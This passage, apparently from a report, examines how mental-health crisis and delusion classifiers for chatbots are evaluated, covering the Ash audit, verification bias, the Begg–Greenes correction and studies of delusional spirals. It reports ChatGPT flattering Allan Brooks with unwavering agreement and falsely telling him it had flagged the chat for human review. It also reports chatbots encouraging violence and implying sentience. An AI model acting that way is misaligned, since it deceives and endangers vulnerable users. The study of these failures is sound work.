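| Prevalence | 33% | 5.4% |
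| Sensitivity | 99% | 97.5% |
| Specificity | 12% | 97.0% |
| Precision | 35% | 66% |

In the retrospective test, the model was barely better than flagging every message, which would have given a precision of 33%. The team had enriched that sample with messages from the week before a patient's recorded crisis, and even the non-crisis messages often sounded desperate. In live use, non-crisis messages included simple thank-you notes. The retrospective test therefore made the model look worse than it was in use, the opposite of what happened with Verily's artificial messages.

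The live results in the table apply only to messages that had passed the word filter. In total, there were 102,471 patient messages in October 2022, of which about 0.55% were crises. At that prevalence, a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 97.0% would give a precision of only 15%. The filter raised precision by removing about 90% of the messages, nearly all of them harmless. The specialists received about 780 alerts that month, or 25 a day, and the usual time before one of them saw a crisis message fell from more than nine hours to around ten minutes.

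Some of the figures are uncertain. Nobody systematically read the messages that the system left unflagged, so specialists knew of a missed crisis only if other staff reported it. Swaminathan and colleagues count four crises missed by the word filter in one part of the paper and 28 in another, which puts the whole system's sensitivity at either 97% or 93%. The model's cut-off in the live test was probably higher than the 0.01 they list for both tests, because half of the live non-crises scored at least 0.019 but only 3% of those that got past the filter drew an alert.

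### Language models with clinicians on call

More recent systems use language models to find possible crises but still have people assess them. In Sona, Claude Opus 4.7 reads the full transcript after each conversation and alerts clinicians if it finds signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent harm to others. A questionnaire answer about suicidal thoughts also triggers an alert. Glasner and colleagues tested the classifier on dialogues from Byun and colleagues' dataset. It flagged all 58 dialogues with active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged two of 309 others. The comparison group left out dialogues with ambiguous warning signs, so the specificity of 99.4% was measured on easier non-cases.

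In the second phase of the study, 650 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety used the app. It raised 284 alerts about 172 of them, but only 50 of the alerts came from conversations. Clinicians completed 71 suicide risk assessments with the people they reached. In 41 assessments, the person reported recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt, and in only one, the person was thinking about suicide at that moment. Among the assessed alerts, precision was 58% for recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt and 1.4% for suicidal thoughts at the time of the assessment. A precision of 58% may be high enough to justify a clinician's call, but 1.4% is far too low to justify sending the police without one.

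Across both phases, 365 alerts led to one welfare check by police. A clinician requested it after the person described concrete plans for suicide. The person denied any intent when officers arrived.

Clinicians in the second phase began trying to reach people about 12 minutes after an alert on average, but they reached only 42% of those alerted. If B would be 20 times C when clinicians reached everyone, and the people they couldn't reach gained nothing, this contact rate would lower the ratio to about 8.4 and raise the threshold for human review from 4.8% to about 11%.

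## The Ash audit: what is missed when only flagged conversations are checked

Cerebral's crisis specialists read every message that the company's system flagged, but nobody systematically read the rest. An audit of Ash, a therapy chatbot, looked for the cases that such a system misses. It found three failures in 20,000 conversations and reported a false-negative rate of 0.38%. That figure is not the share of at-risk conversations that Ash's safeguards missed, which is what a false-negative rate would normally mean here. That share is probably higher, and the audit could not rule out that it is much higher.

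*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash.

### How the audit worked

Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot itself should respond to signs of risk by giving crisis resources, such as 988, the American crisis line. A separate classifier reads the user's messages without seeing the chatbot's replies. In this classifier, a fast model first flags anything possibly relevant, then a slower language model confirms or rejects each flag. A confirmed flag brings up a banner with crisis resources and puts Ash under closer monitoring for up to five turns.

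The target condition was suicidal thoughts or self-injury without suicidal intent, and the unit of analysis was a session (one conversation). The researchers drew 10,000 sessions from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to let researchers use their data. An LLM judge, which the team had refined by comparing its ratings with psychologists' ratings, then read every session four times.

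Two licensed clinical psychologists reviewed the sessions that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not. They agreed on 97% of these sessions, and a third psychologist decided the rest.

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | – |
| Sessions the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, sessions the classifier also flagged | 300 | 156 | 456 |
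| Sessions the clinicians reviewed | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Cases the clinicians confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed cases in which the chatbot gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| Confirmed cases without crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The team tightened the judge's threshold between the two batches. In September, a session was flagged if at least one of the judge's four runs flagged it, and in December at least three had to. The stricter rule made better use of the clinicians' time, since they confirmed a case in 16% of the sessions they read from September and 51% of those from December. But they read no December sessions that the judge had flagged only once or twice. All three failures came from September, and the absence of failures in December is weaker evidence than it looks, because similar sessions may have fallen below the new threshold.

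None of the three failures involved suicidal thoughts. In one, the user's last message was only the letters "SH", which the clinicians took to mean self-harm. In another, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash talked the user through an urge to self-harm, again without giving a number, and the user later left a grateful comment. Stamatis and colleagues reasonably call these edge cases, but the audit could find failures only in conversations that had been flagged.

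### The sessions nobody checked

Partial verification, or checking only some items against the reference standard, often causes verification bias in medical studies. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major journals that found verification bias in 54% of them. Usually researchers check the positive results and neglect the negative ones. The Ash audit used a less common form of partial verification, in which clinicians read only the sessions where the two models disagreed in one particular direction.

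| | Judge flagged | Judge did not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flagged | 456 sessions, not reviewed | Not reviewed |
| Classifier did not flag | 344 sessions, all reviewed | Not reviewed |

The main review therefore provided no information about the 19,200 sessions in the right-hand column. No clinician read the cases that both the judge and the classifier missed, and language models tend to make the same errors.

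The judge's instructions may have added to this. The published prompt described each session as one the detection system had not flagged. That was false for at least 456 sessions, and where it was true, it may have made the judge more likely to agree with the classifier. Ransohoff and Feinstein had warned against this kind of influence.

The prompt also defined the target condition more narrowly than the clinicians seem to have. It excluded urges to self-harm that a user was resisting with coping strategies. The third failure comes close to that description, yet the clinicians counted it as a case. They saw it only because at least one of the judge's four runs flagged it despite this exclusion.

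The audit did not measure false alarms either. The clinicians did not review the classifier's flags, so its precision and specificity are unknown. The first version of the paper argues that a false positive does much less harm in a chatbot than in a clinic, where it can lead to an unnecessary hospital stay, but the judge's prompt calls false positives "deeply harmful" because they distress users and damage their trust.

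### What the 0.38% measures

The 0.38% is 3/800, the number of known failures divided by the number of sessions the judge flagged. The denominator of a false-negative rate should include only true cases, but the clinicians had read at least 264 of those 800 sessions and found no risk.

The same three failures give very different percentages with different denominators.

| Denominator | Calculation | Result |
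|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 3/20,000 | 0.015% |
| Sessions the judge flagged | 3/800 | 0.38% |
| Judge-flagged sessions, minus those the clinicians rejected | 3/536 | 0.56% |
| Confirmed cases that the classifier missed | 3/80 | 3.75% |

The first row shows how rarely a conversation ended in a known failure. That rate would be low on any service where few people mention self-harm, however bad the safeguards. The last row covers only the cases the classifier missed, and shows how often the chatbot failed to give crisis resources in those cases.

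The third row comes closest to a real miss rate, but it counts all 456 unreviewed sessions as true cases and leaves out any true cases the judge missed.

A worse judge can improve the 3/800 figure. If the judge had flagged 3,000 sessions and the clinicians had still found three failures, the rate would have been 0.1%, with no change in Ash's safety.

Different denominators also undermine the paper's comparison between benchmarks and live use. Its abstract reports far higher failure rates on the test sets than in deployment. On one set of 30 suicide-related questions, for example, Ash answered directly 11% of the time. But every question in that set concerns suicide or possible means of suicide, whereas most live sessions involve neither. The test also defined failure differently, by counting direct answers, and a direct answer isn't necessarily unsafe, as the revised paper notes. Ash never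 answered the high-risk questions directly but did answer 27% of the low-risk ones, such as one about common precedents for suicide. The researchers also ran the test on the chatbot alone, without the classifier. So the gap between 11% and 0.38% does not show that the benchmark exaggerated Ash's risk.

### How many cases the classifier caught

Among the sessions that the judge flagged, the classifier caught at most 456 cases and missed 80. Its sensitivity was therefore at most 456/536, or 85%, and any cases that both models missed would lower this limit further.

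This is an upper limit because no clinician checked the 456. Clinicians rejected most of the judge's flags in the sessions they read. The 456 are more likely to be genuine, since two models agreed on them, but some are probably false alarms. If half were false alarms, the classifier would have caught 228 of 308 cases, or 74%.

The audit in effect used clinicians as the reference standard for the classifier's negative results and a language model as the standard for its positive ones. Pavlou and colleagues describe a similar problem in a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Of 131 patients whose scans looked normal or nearly normal, only 57 had an angiogram, the reference test, and the researchers judged the other 74 by a different standard. In both cases, the accuracy figures depend partly on which patients or sessions got the better check.

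The chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases, so a miss by the classifier often made little difference to the user. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not respond, but the chatbot remembered what the symbols meant and offered help. These cases are good evidence for having two independent safeguards, but they don't make the classifier more accurate, and users in those 77 sessions still went without the banner and the closer monitoring.

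### How the claim changed

In the abstract of the paper's first version, the researchers give 0.38% as the "end-to-end system false negative rate" among sessions the judge flagged. In the discussion, they also call 3/20,000 a "false negative rate". They warn that 0.38% is a lower bound because the clinicians read only a selected group of sessions. But they conclude that layered safeguards may achieve high sensitivity in real conversations, although the audit did not measure sensitivity there.

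Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, reported the figure in his column *Chatbot Safety* on the day Slingshot released the paper (Insel, 2026). He described the 800 sessions as ones the judge had flagged as high risk and the three failures as "false negatives" among them. A reader could easily conclude that Ash missed fewer than one in 250 people in danger. Insel found the results reassuring but pointed out that nobody knew how many cases the judge had missed.

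Insel also questioned what the audit counts as success. An end-to-end success in the Ash audit means only that the user saw crisis resources. Chatbots commonly respond to risk by showing a hotline number, but there is little evidence that this helps. In the one study of uptake that the column mentions, about a third of users said they would follow through, and the researchers did not verify how many called.

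The revised version of *Beyond Simulations* is more careful. It relabels 3/800 as a "within-pipeline" figure, meaning it applies only to sessions the judge had selected. Its methods section, however, defines the measure as a share of the sessions that clinicians confirmed, which would be 3/80. The first version suggested that other researchers could easily apply the method to other risks, but the revision says each new risk would need its own judge prompt and clinician check. The most important change is a second review, which addresses the sessions nobody had read.

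### Six cases in 600 sessions

For this second review, clinicians blinded to the models' verdicts read 600 sessions drawn at random, whether or not either model had flagged them. They found six sessions with suicide or self-harm risk. The judge had flagged all six, and all six users had received crisis resources. The judge had also flagged five sessions without any risk, so its precision was 6/11, or 55%.

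With no failures in 600 sessions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5% on failures per conversation. This small number isn't reassuring, because only about 1% of the conversations involved any risk. If the true failure rate were 0.5%, Ash would be failing about half of the users who needed help.

The miss rate depends on the six cases alone, because the other 594 sessions contained nothing for Ash to miss. With no misses in six cases, the exact formula behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%. The review is therefore compatible with a system that misses no cases and with one that misses more than a third of them. The judge's sensitivity is just as uncertain and could be as low as 61%.

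To bring the upper limit on the miss rate down to 5%, clinicians would have to find about 60 cases, none of which the classifier had missed. At a prevalence of 1%, that means reading about 6,000 random sessions. A limit of 1% would take about 30,000.

The second review helps estimate the total number of cases. Six cases in 600 sessions suggests about 200 in 20,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 75 to 430. The clinicians had already confirmed 80 cases that the classifier missed, so if there were 200 in total, its sensitivity was at most 60%. Even if there were 430, its sensitivity was at most 81%. These estimates assume that the 600 sessions resemble the 20,000 and that the clinicians applied the same definition in both reviews.

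If we use the same estimate of 200 cases, the three known failures would be 1.5% of cases, about four times the published 0.38%. There may also be failures that the judge never flagged. The random sample contained 589 sessions without a judge flag, and none was a case, so by the rule of three, up to 0.51% of the 19,200 unflagged sessions (about 98) could still be cases. At the extreme, which the data do not exclude, the classifier and the chatbot both missed all of these, and there would be about 100 failures instead of three.

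Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that 600 sessions are too few to detect rare kinds of failure, and that 0.5% isn't an estimate of the system's sensitivity.

### The Begg–Greenes correction

A company that reviews all of its flagged chats and a random sample of the others can estimate sensitivity directly. Begg and Greenes's correction uses the chats reviewers have read to estimate what is in the unread ones.

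Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 chats and flags 1,000. Clinicians read all 1,000 and find 300 true cases. They also read a random 2,000 of the 99,000 unflagged chats and find two more. If the company counts only the chats the clinicians read, the classifier seems to have caught 300 of 302 cases.

The clinicians read about a fiftieth of the 99,000 unflagged chats and found two missed cases, a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the full set of unflagged chats would contain 99 missed cases, so the classifier caught about 300 of 399.

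| | Reviewed chats only | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases | 300 | 300 |
| Unflagged cases | 2 | 99 |
| Flagged non-cases | 700 | 700 |
| Unflagged non-cases | 1,998 | 98,901 |
| Sensitivity | 99.3% | 75.2% |
| Specificity | 74.1% | 99.3% |
| Precision | 30% | 30% |

The general formula is:

corrected sensitivity = (flagged chats × share of them that are cases) / (flagged chats × share of them that are cases + unflagged chats × share of them that are cases)

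Reviewers estimate each share from the chats they read. They don't have to read every flagged chat, as long as they read a random sample.

In this example, the uncorrected figures suggest that the classifier misses almost nothing but raises many false alarms, while the corrected figures indicate that it misses a quarter of cases and rarely flags a harmless chat. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a medical example of the same reversal. Among patients who went on to have a biopsy, a cancer scan has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. After correction, these become 57% and 91%.

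The correction assumes that only the test result influenced which items reviewers checked. If staff read unflagged chats because a user complained or a relative called, those chats are more likely than others to contain a crisis, so extrapolating from them would overstate the number of missed cases. Precision can be biased for the same reason. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, predictive values are unbiased when the test result alone decides who gets the reference test, but not when other information about the patient also influences that decision.

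*Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* describes a screening test given to 290 participants. The researchers followed up all 85 whom the test had classed as at risk, but only the first 92 of the 205 it had classed as low risk. They then used the Begg–Greenes method to estimate outcomes for the remaining 113. This works if the 113 resembled the 92, which would have been more likely if the 92 had been chosen at random. A company that reviews the first 2,000 unflagged chats of the month takes the same risk, since a holiday or a change to the chatbot could make later chats different.

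### Why a few missed cases matter so much

The corrected sensitivity of 75% depends on the two cases the clinicians found in their 2,000 chats. If they had found one case, it would have been 86%, and if they had found four, it would have been 60%. The 95% confidence interval for two cases in 2,000 corresponds to between 12 and 358 missed cases in the full set, which gives a sensitivity between about 46% and 96%.

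If the clinicians had found no missed cases, the formula would have given a sensitivity of exactly 100%. Cronin and Vickers found this result in a published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. Of the 435 participants, 122 received the reference examination, and the study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have lowered that to 70%. The same problem applies to the Ash review of 600 sessions, in which clinicians found no failures.

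Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which only 10% received the reference test. They measured accuracy with the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. The true value was 0.75. The corrected estimates were close to that on average, but 95% of them fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A study of 100 people who all received the reference test would have been about as precise.

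The precision of a corrected sensitivity depends on how many missed cases the reviewers find, not on how many people are in the study. A heart-scan study with 32 missed cases reported a corrected sensitivity of 65%, and Cronin and Vickers calculate that 25 or 40 missed cases would have changed it by only about three percentage points. In the invented chat example, reviewers would have to read a random sample of about 30,000 unflagged chats to find 30 missed cases, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes a chat. The range for sensitivity would then narrow to between 68% and 82%.

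Statisticians continue to refine the correction. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) proposes two methods intended to improve on an earlier one that had little bias but large standard errors. A better method makes fuller use of the missed cases that reviewers have found, but two such cases would still provide little data.

### Which unflagged chats to read

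Reviewers can find more missed cases by reading the chats that the classifier almost flagged. The company does this through stratified sampling. It divides the unflagged chats into groups, samples some more heavily than others, and scales up each group's result separately.

*Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, a study of cervical screening in India, shows how this works with several tests. The researchers gave 2,331 women three tests each and sorted them into eight groups by their combination of positive and negative results. Only 670 had a biopsy result. The researchers weighted these women to represent everyone in their group, including women who had tested negative and never had the full examination. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of the Begg–Greenes method that serves the same purpose for two or three screening tests.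 An auditor of Ash could sort conversations into four groups by the classifier's and the judge's verdicts and review a random sample from each.

Sampling more heavily near the threshold helps only up to a point. Suppose that 4,000 of the 99,000 unflagged chats scored just below the classifier's threshold and contain 80 of the 99 missed cases, while the other 95,000 contain the remaining 19. The company can review 2,000 chats. The last column gives the standard error, which is how far the company's estimate of the number of missed cases would typically be from the true 99.

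| Reviews just below the threshold | Reviews of the other chats | Missed cases found, on average | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 (simple random sample) | 1,919 | 2 | 69 |
| 600 | 1,400 | 12 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 45 |
| 1,900 | 100 | 38 | 135 |

Moving reviews towards the threshold improves the estimate at first, but the last plan gives the worst estimate even though it finds the most missed cases. It includes only 100 reviews of the other chats, so each one stands for 950 chats. Usually the reviewers would find no cases among those 100 and underestimate the total, but a single case would add 950 to the estimate. The best plan puts about 70% of the reviews into chats that the classifier scored as safest.

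If the company wants examples to improve the classifier, it should read mostly near misses. If it wants to measure the classifier's sensitivity, it also needs to read a good number of chats that look harmless, because the most serious errors would be there, such as missing a user who writes in code or never uses any of the expected words.

The Ash audit had elements of both approaches. Clinicians reviewed 344 sessions that the judge had singled out and found 80 cases that the classifier had missed. The random sample covered everything else but was small. In an audit designed to measure sensitivity, clinicians would have reviewed some of the 456 sessions that both models flagged, and more of those that neither flagged.

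### The cost in privacy

A random sample is the only way to find cases that every detector missed, but few of the chats in it involve the risk. Clinicians read 594 Ash sessions without any suicide or self-harm risk to find six with it. In the invented example, they would read 1,998 harmless chats to find two missed cases. People tell a therapy chatbot about affairs, abuse and illness, and a random draw, unlike a flag, gives the company no reason to read a particular person's chat.

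The Ash researchers limited the intrusion by using de-identified transcripts from people who had opted in, and a university ethics board approved the study. Requiring consent makes the sample less representative, though. According to the revised paper, people who share their data may differ from other users in how distressed they are or how much they trust the app. Someone hiding a plan for suicide might well decline to take part. If so, the audit would underestimate both the number of cases and the proportion that the safeguards miss, and weighting by classifier score would not reveal the error.

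A clinician who finds a missed crisis in a de-identified transcript may have no way to contact the person. A company could keep a protected link back to the account for emergencies, but users would then have less privacy than the word "de-identified" suggests. The company would also have to read the chats within hours for contact to be of much use, whereas an audit like Ash's reviews sessions that have already ended.

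Using a language model as the reviewer would spare users from having a stranger read their chats, and it would make samples of 30,000 affordable. But a model can replace clinicians only to the extent that its errors are known, and measuring them requires clinicians to read some of the chats it labels harmless. A company can reduce the number of chats clinicians read by having a model review a large random sample, then having clinicians read everything it flags and a smaller random share of the rest. That share still has to be large enough to contain cases. In the Ash review, 589 sessions without a judge flag contained none, which left the judge's miss rate almost as uncertain as before.

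## Delusion reinforcement: classifiers tested on the chats of people already harmed

The Ash study sampled conversations from users in general, so nearly all were harmless. Research on delusion reinforcement has often started with people already known to have been harmed. Their chats contain enough delusional messages to study in detail, but researchers can't use them to estimate how often a classifier would raise false alarms about everyone else.

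### Nineteen people's chats

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people reportedly harmed psychologically by their chatbot use. Many of the participants came from a support group. About half had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of faster-than-light travel, and about half had discussed whether the chatbot was sentient.

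The researchers defined 28 behaviors. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched a definition, using the three previous messages as context. The cutoff for a match was 7 for most behaviors and 9 for those about suicide and violence. The model labeled 15.5% of user messages as delusional thinking and 21.2% of chatbot messages as claiming or implying sentience.

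Moore and colleagues aimed to describe these chats, not to build a detector. They left out logs with no evidence of delusions, and they state that their codes cannot separate delusional chats from others. Some codes, such as praise for the user's ideas, would match many ordinary chats. They recommend using the tool only to produce broad statistics or to select messages for people to review.

Even as descriptions, the figures depend heavily on a few people. One participant's log contains 31% of the messages, and the two longest logs together contain 48%.

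### Ten flagged messages and ten random ones

To check the model's labels, the researchers drew 20 messages for each code, ten that the model had flagged and ten chosen at random. Three raters judged each of the 560 messages without seeing the model's label, and their majority view was the reference standard. The model's labels matched the majority view on 77.9% of messages, for a kappa of 0.566, compared with 0.613 among the raters themselves.

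The paper's appendix gives separate results for the two halves of the sample.

| | Drawn as flagged | Drawn at random | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 280 | 280 | 560 |
| True cases | 166 | 25 | 191 |
| Accuracy | 68.6% | 87.1% | 77.9% |
| Precision | 65.6% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| Sensitivity | 98.8% | 76.0% | 95.8% |
| Specificity | 24.6% | 88.2% | 68.6% |

The pooled accuracy of 77.9% is the average of 68.6% on flagged messages and 87.1% on random ones, because the researchers drew equal numbers of each. With the same model and raters, accuracy would have been about 85% if they had drawn nine random messages for every flagged one, and about 70% if they had drawn nine flagged messages for every random one. No group of users sends messages in any of these proportions, so 77.9% isn't the model's accuracy on anyone's chats, even those of the 19 participants.

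The flagged half gives only a rough estimate of precision because it has ten messages per code. The random half can give sensitivity and specificity for these participants, but it contains only 25 true cases across 28 codes, so the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is wide, from about 55% to 91%. The pooled sensitivity of 95.8% is too high because half of the sample was chosen from messages the model had flagged.

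Precision differs between the halves partly because the flagged half gives every code equal weight, while common codes dominate the flags in the random half. Two of the most common codes were among the least reliable. Raters confirmed 4 of 13 flags for telling users that they or their ideas had grand significance, and 3 of 9 for summarizing what the user had said.

For delusional thinking by users, the model flagged 12 of the 20 messages, and the raters confirmed eight. They also found two cases among the eight unflagged messages. The estimated sensitivity is about 33% after the Begg–Greenes correction, compared with 80% (8 out of 10) before it. The correction is needed because unflagged messages made up about 85% of all user messages but only 40% of this sample. Given the uncertainty in the rate of missed cases, estimated from two out of eight messages, the sensitivity could be anywhere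 from 16% to 79%.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same labels and reports 67% precision and 80% recall for user messages. Those are the uncorrected ratios from the 20 messages. A reader of this paper alone could easily mistake the 80% for the share of delusional messages that the model finds.

### Reading every flag

Two of the researchers read every message the model had flagged for a user's suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85% precision) and 82 of the 133 flags for violent thoughts (62%).

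This review also gives a good estimate of the false-positive rate. Mehta and colleagues count about 181,000 user messages in almost the same set of chats, and nearly all of them are non-cases. The false-positive rate is therefore about 0.007% for suicidal thoughts (12 false alarms) and 0.03% for violent thoughts (51 false alarms). In the 20-message check, the model wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 messages without suicidal thoughts, or 17%. This is about 2,500 times the rate estimated from the review, because the researchers deliberately included flagged messages in the check.

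If the 0.007% false-positive rate held for ordinary ChatGPT users, precision at OpenAI's estimated rate of suicidal messages would be about 60%, even if the code caught only a fifth of them. That is far higher than any precision projected from the curated tests in earlier sections. But the false-positive rate comes from only 19 people, whose slang, fiction and jokes may differ from other users'.

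The review can't show how many suicidal messages the model missed, because nobody read all the unflagged ones. The 20-message check included ten unflagged messages for this code and found no misses, which is compatible with a miss in up to 26% of unflagged messages. If one unflagged user message in 10,000 expressed suicidal thoughts, the model would have missed about 18 and its sensitivity would be 79%. If one in 1,000 did, it would have missed about 180 and its sensitivity would be 28%. Some misses are likely, because the researchers chose the strict cut-off of 9 to maximize precision.

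Including the missed messages could also change the findings about chatbots. Moore and colleagues report that chatbots discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help after 56% of the confirmed suicidal messages. That figure covers only messages explicit enough for the model to flag. Chatbots may respond differently to veiled messages, and the study can't show whether they do.

The paper also reports that chatbots encouraged violence after a third of the 82 confirmed violent messages. It describes a full review of the users' messages, but not of the chatbots' replies. In the 20-message check for replies that facilitate violence, raters confirmed only 3 of 10 flags. Precision is probably higher just after a violent message, where such replies are more common, but the one-third figure is still much less certain than the count of 82.

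### From harmed users to ordinary ones

Suppose that a code for delusional thinking is correct for 80% of the messages it flags among people like these participants, where 15.5% of all messages qualify. The odds that a message qualifies are 0.155/0.845, or 0.183, before a flag and 0.8/0.2, or 4, after it. The flag's likelihood ratio is therefore 4/0.183, or about 22.

At OpenAI's estimated prevalence of 0.01% for messages with signs of psychosis or mania, the same likelihood ratio gives a precision of about 0.2%. A reviewer would read about 460 false alarms for each true case. The 20-message check found a precision of 67% for user delusions rather than 80%, and using that figure would lower the precision at OpenAI's prevalence to about 0.1%.

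The example assumes that error rates stay the same, which is unlikely. The non-delusional messages in these logs come from people who spent weeks discussing cosmic destiny and conscious machines, so many are probably hard to tell from delusional ones. Most messages from ordinary users are about homework or code, and the model should rarely flag those. But for a flag to be more likely right than wrong at a prevalence of 0.01%, the false-positive rate would have to fall by a factor of about 460 with no loss of sensitivity. Only a test on ordinary users' chats could show whether it falls that far.

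### Allan Brooks's conversation

Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, spent three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could bring down the internet. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. When Brooks began to realize what had happened, ChatGPT told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do.

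Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran classifiers on part of Brooks's ChatGPT transcript. Futurism reported that OpenAI had already released the classifiers as part of its research with MIT. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

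Adler argued that OpenAI had tools that could detect this behavior but had not connected them to the rest of its safety system. His test gives limited support to the claim that the tools could detect it, since the classifiers repeatedly flagged messages in a conversation that did serious harm. But the 85% figure is the share of messages flagged, not a measure of accuracy. All 200 messages came from one person's chat, so he tested the classifiers on only one harmful conversation.

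The test also says nothing about false alarms. The value of a flag depends on how often the same classifier fires in harmless chats.

| Share of messages flagged in harmless chats | Likelihood ratio, if 85% are flagged in harmful ones |
|---|---|
| 85% | 1 |
| 8.5% | 10 |
| 0.85% | 100 |

In the first row, a flag is no evidence of harm. That scenario is plausible because ChatGPT was then known for agreeing with its users too readily. If it also agreed unwaveringly with people who asked it to improve a cover letter, the classifier would correctly flag those replies for agreement, but the flags would not help find people like Brooks.

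### What to compare it with

A fair test needs comparison chats that resemble Brooks's in every respect except the delusion. They should come from the same version of ChatGPT and include very long conversations. Otherwise, the classifier might succeed just by detecting an older model or a long conversation.

Fiction and role-play are the most obvious comparisons. Someone who asks a chatbot to speak as an awakened machine may produce the same sentences as someone who believes it is one. Moore and colleagues' codebook excludes fiction and requires signs of genuine belief, but they needed many rounds of revision to get the model to separate role-play from sincere statements. The two can also overlap. One participant grew attached to a character while writing a screenplay with the chatbot, and eventually developed romantic feelings for the chatbot playing it.

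Religious belief is also difficult to classify because the codebook excludes commonly held beliefs, such as astrology and the main religions, even if they may be false. To apply this rule, a classifier needs information about which beliefs are common in the user's community. A new convert or a member of a small church may write about prophecy in ways that an outsider finds alarming.

The closest comparison for Brooks himself is a mathematician with an important new result, who might also work on it for weeks, get excited, and hear from a chatbot that the idea is original. The main difference is whether the mathematics is correct, which a classifier that measures only agreement and praise doesn't check.

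Testing on these difficult chats would show where a classifier fails, but measuring how often it fails would take a large random sample of ordinary users. If a classifier flagged none of 300 ordinary users, its false-positive rate could still be 1%, by the rule of three. At that rate, if 0.07% of weekly users are true cases, as OpenAI estimates, fewer than 7% of the users it flagged would be true cases, even with perfect sensitivity.

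### Can reviewers recognize a delusion from text?

All of these tests need someone to decide which messages are delusional. The standard psychiatric definition of a delusion is a fixed belief that doesn't change despite conflicting evidence. One message can show that a belief is strange, but rarely that it is fixed. A clinician would question the person and perhaps ask the family. A reviewer with a transcript can't do either, and may not know whether the user really is being followed or really has been cheated by a business partner.

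Moore and colleagues therefore defined delusion in a way that reviewers can apply to text, as apparent belief in something physically or logically impossible, or extremely implausible. Their three raters still found the definition hard to apply. All three agreed on 13 of the 20 messages for user delusions, compared with 18 of 20 for suicidal thoughts. One rater dissented on five of the ten messages that the majority called delusional. The researchers had no formal diagnoses to settle these cases, though journalists' reporting and later interviews supported some participants' accounts of what had happened.

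The majority can also be wrong. When the researchers reviewed some disagreements on other codes, they thought the model had probably been right. In one reply, the chatbot claimed to feel the user's feet on the ground. Two of three raters decided this didn't misrepresent the chatbot's abilities, so the model's flag counted as a false positive.

Clinicians also disagree about how a chatbot should reply. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge replies to users in serious mental health situations, and they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. This limits how well an automated grader can appear to perform, though it doesn't measure whether clinicians can recognize a delusional user. If each reply had a right answer, and two equally accurate clinicians made independent errors, each clinician would be right 82% to 87% of the time, so even a perfect grader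 would agree with one clinician only that often.

Some of the disagreement is about what good care is. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) uses seven criteria for replies to people with psychosis, developed with psychologists and psychiatrists. Under one criterion, challenging or questioning the delusion is a fault, because it may lead the person to look for more evidence in its favor. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) instead gives its best score to replies that push back on the delusion.

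OpenAI published an example of a good reply to a user who believed that aircraft were stealing their thoughts. The reply says, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts," and then suggests calming exercises. It would get the best score on the *Lost in Delusion* scale because it pushes back. It would probably have at least two faults under the criteria of Reese and colleagues, who count both pushing back and any practical advice as faults.

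### How label errors change measured accuracy

Errors in the reference standard distort an evaluation most when cases are rare. Suppose a perfect classifier classifies 10,000 messages. Reviewers recognize 90% of the delusional messages and wrongly label 1% of the others as delusional.

| Share truly delusional | Messages reviewers label delusional | Of these, flagged by the classifier | Measured sensitivity |
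|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,550 | 4,500 | 99% |
| 1% | 189 | 90 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 109 | 9 | 8% |

The classifier makes no mistakes in any row. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it still seems to miss more than 90% of cases, because most of the messages that reviewers label delusional are not. Having a second reviewer check every positive label would remove many of these errors and add little work when positives are rare.

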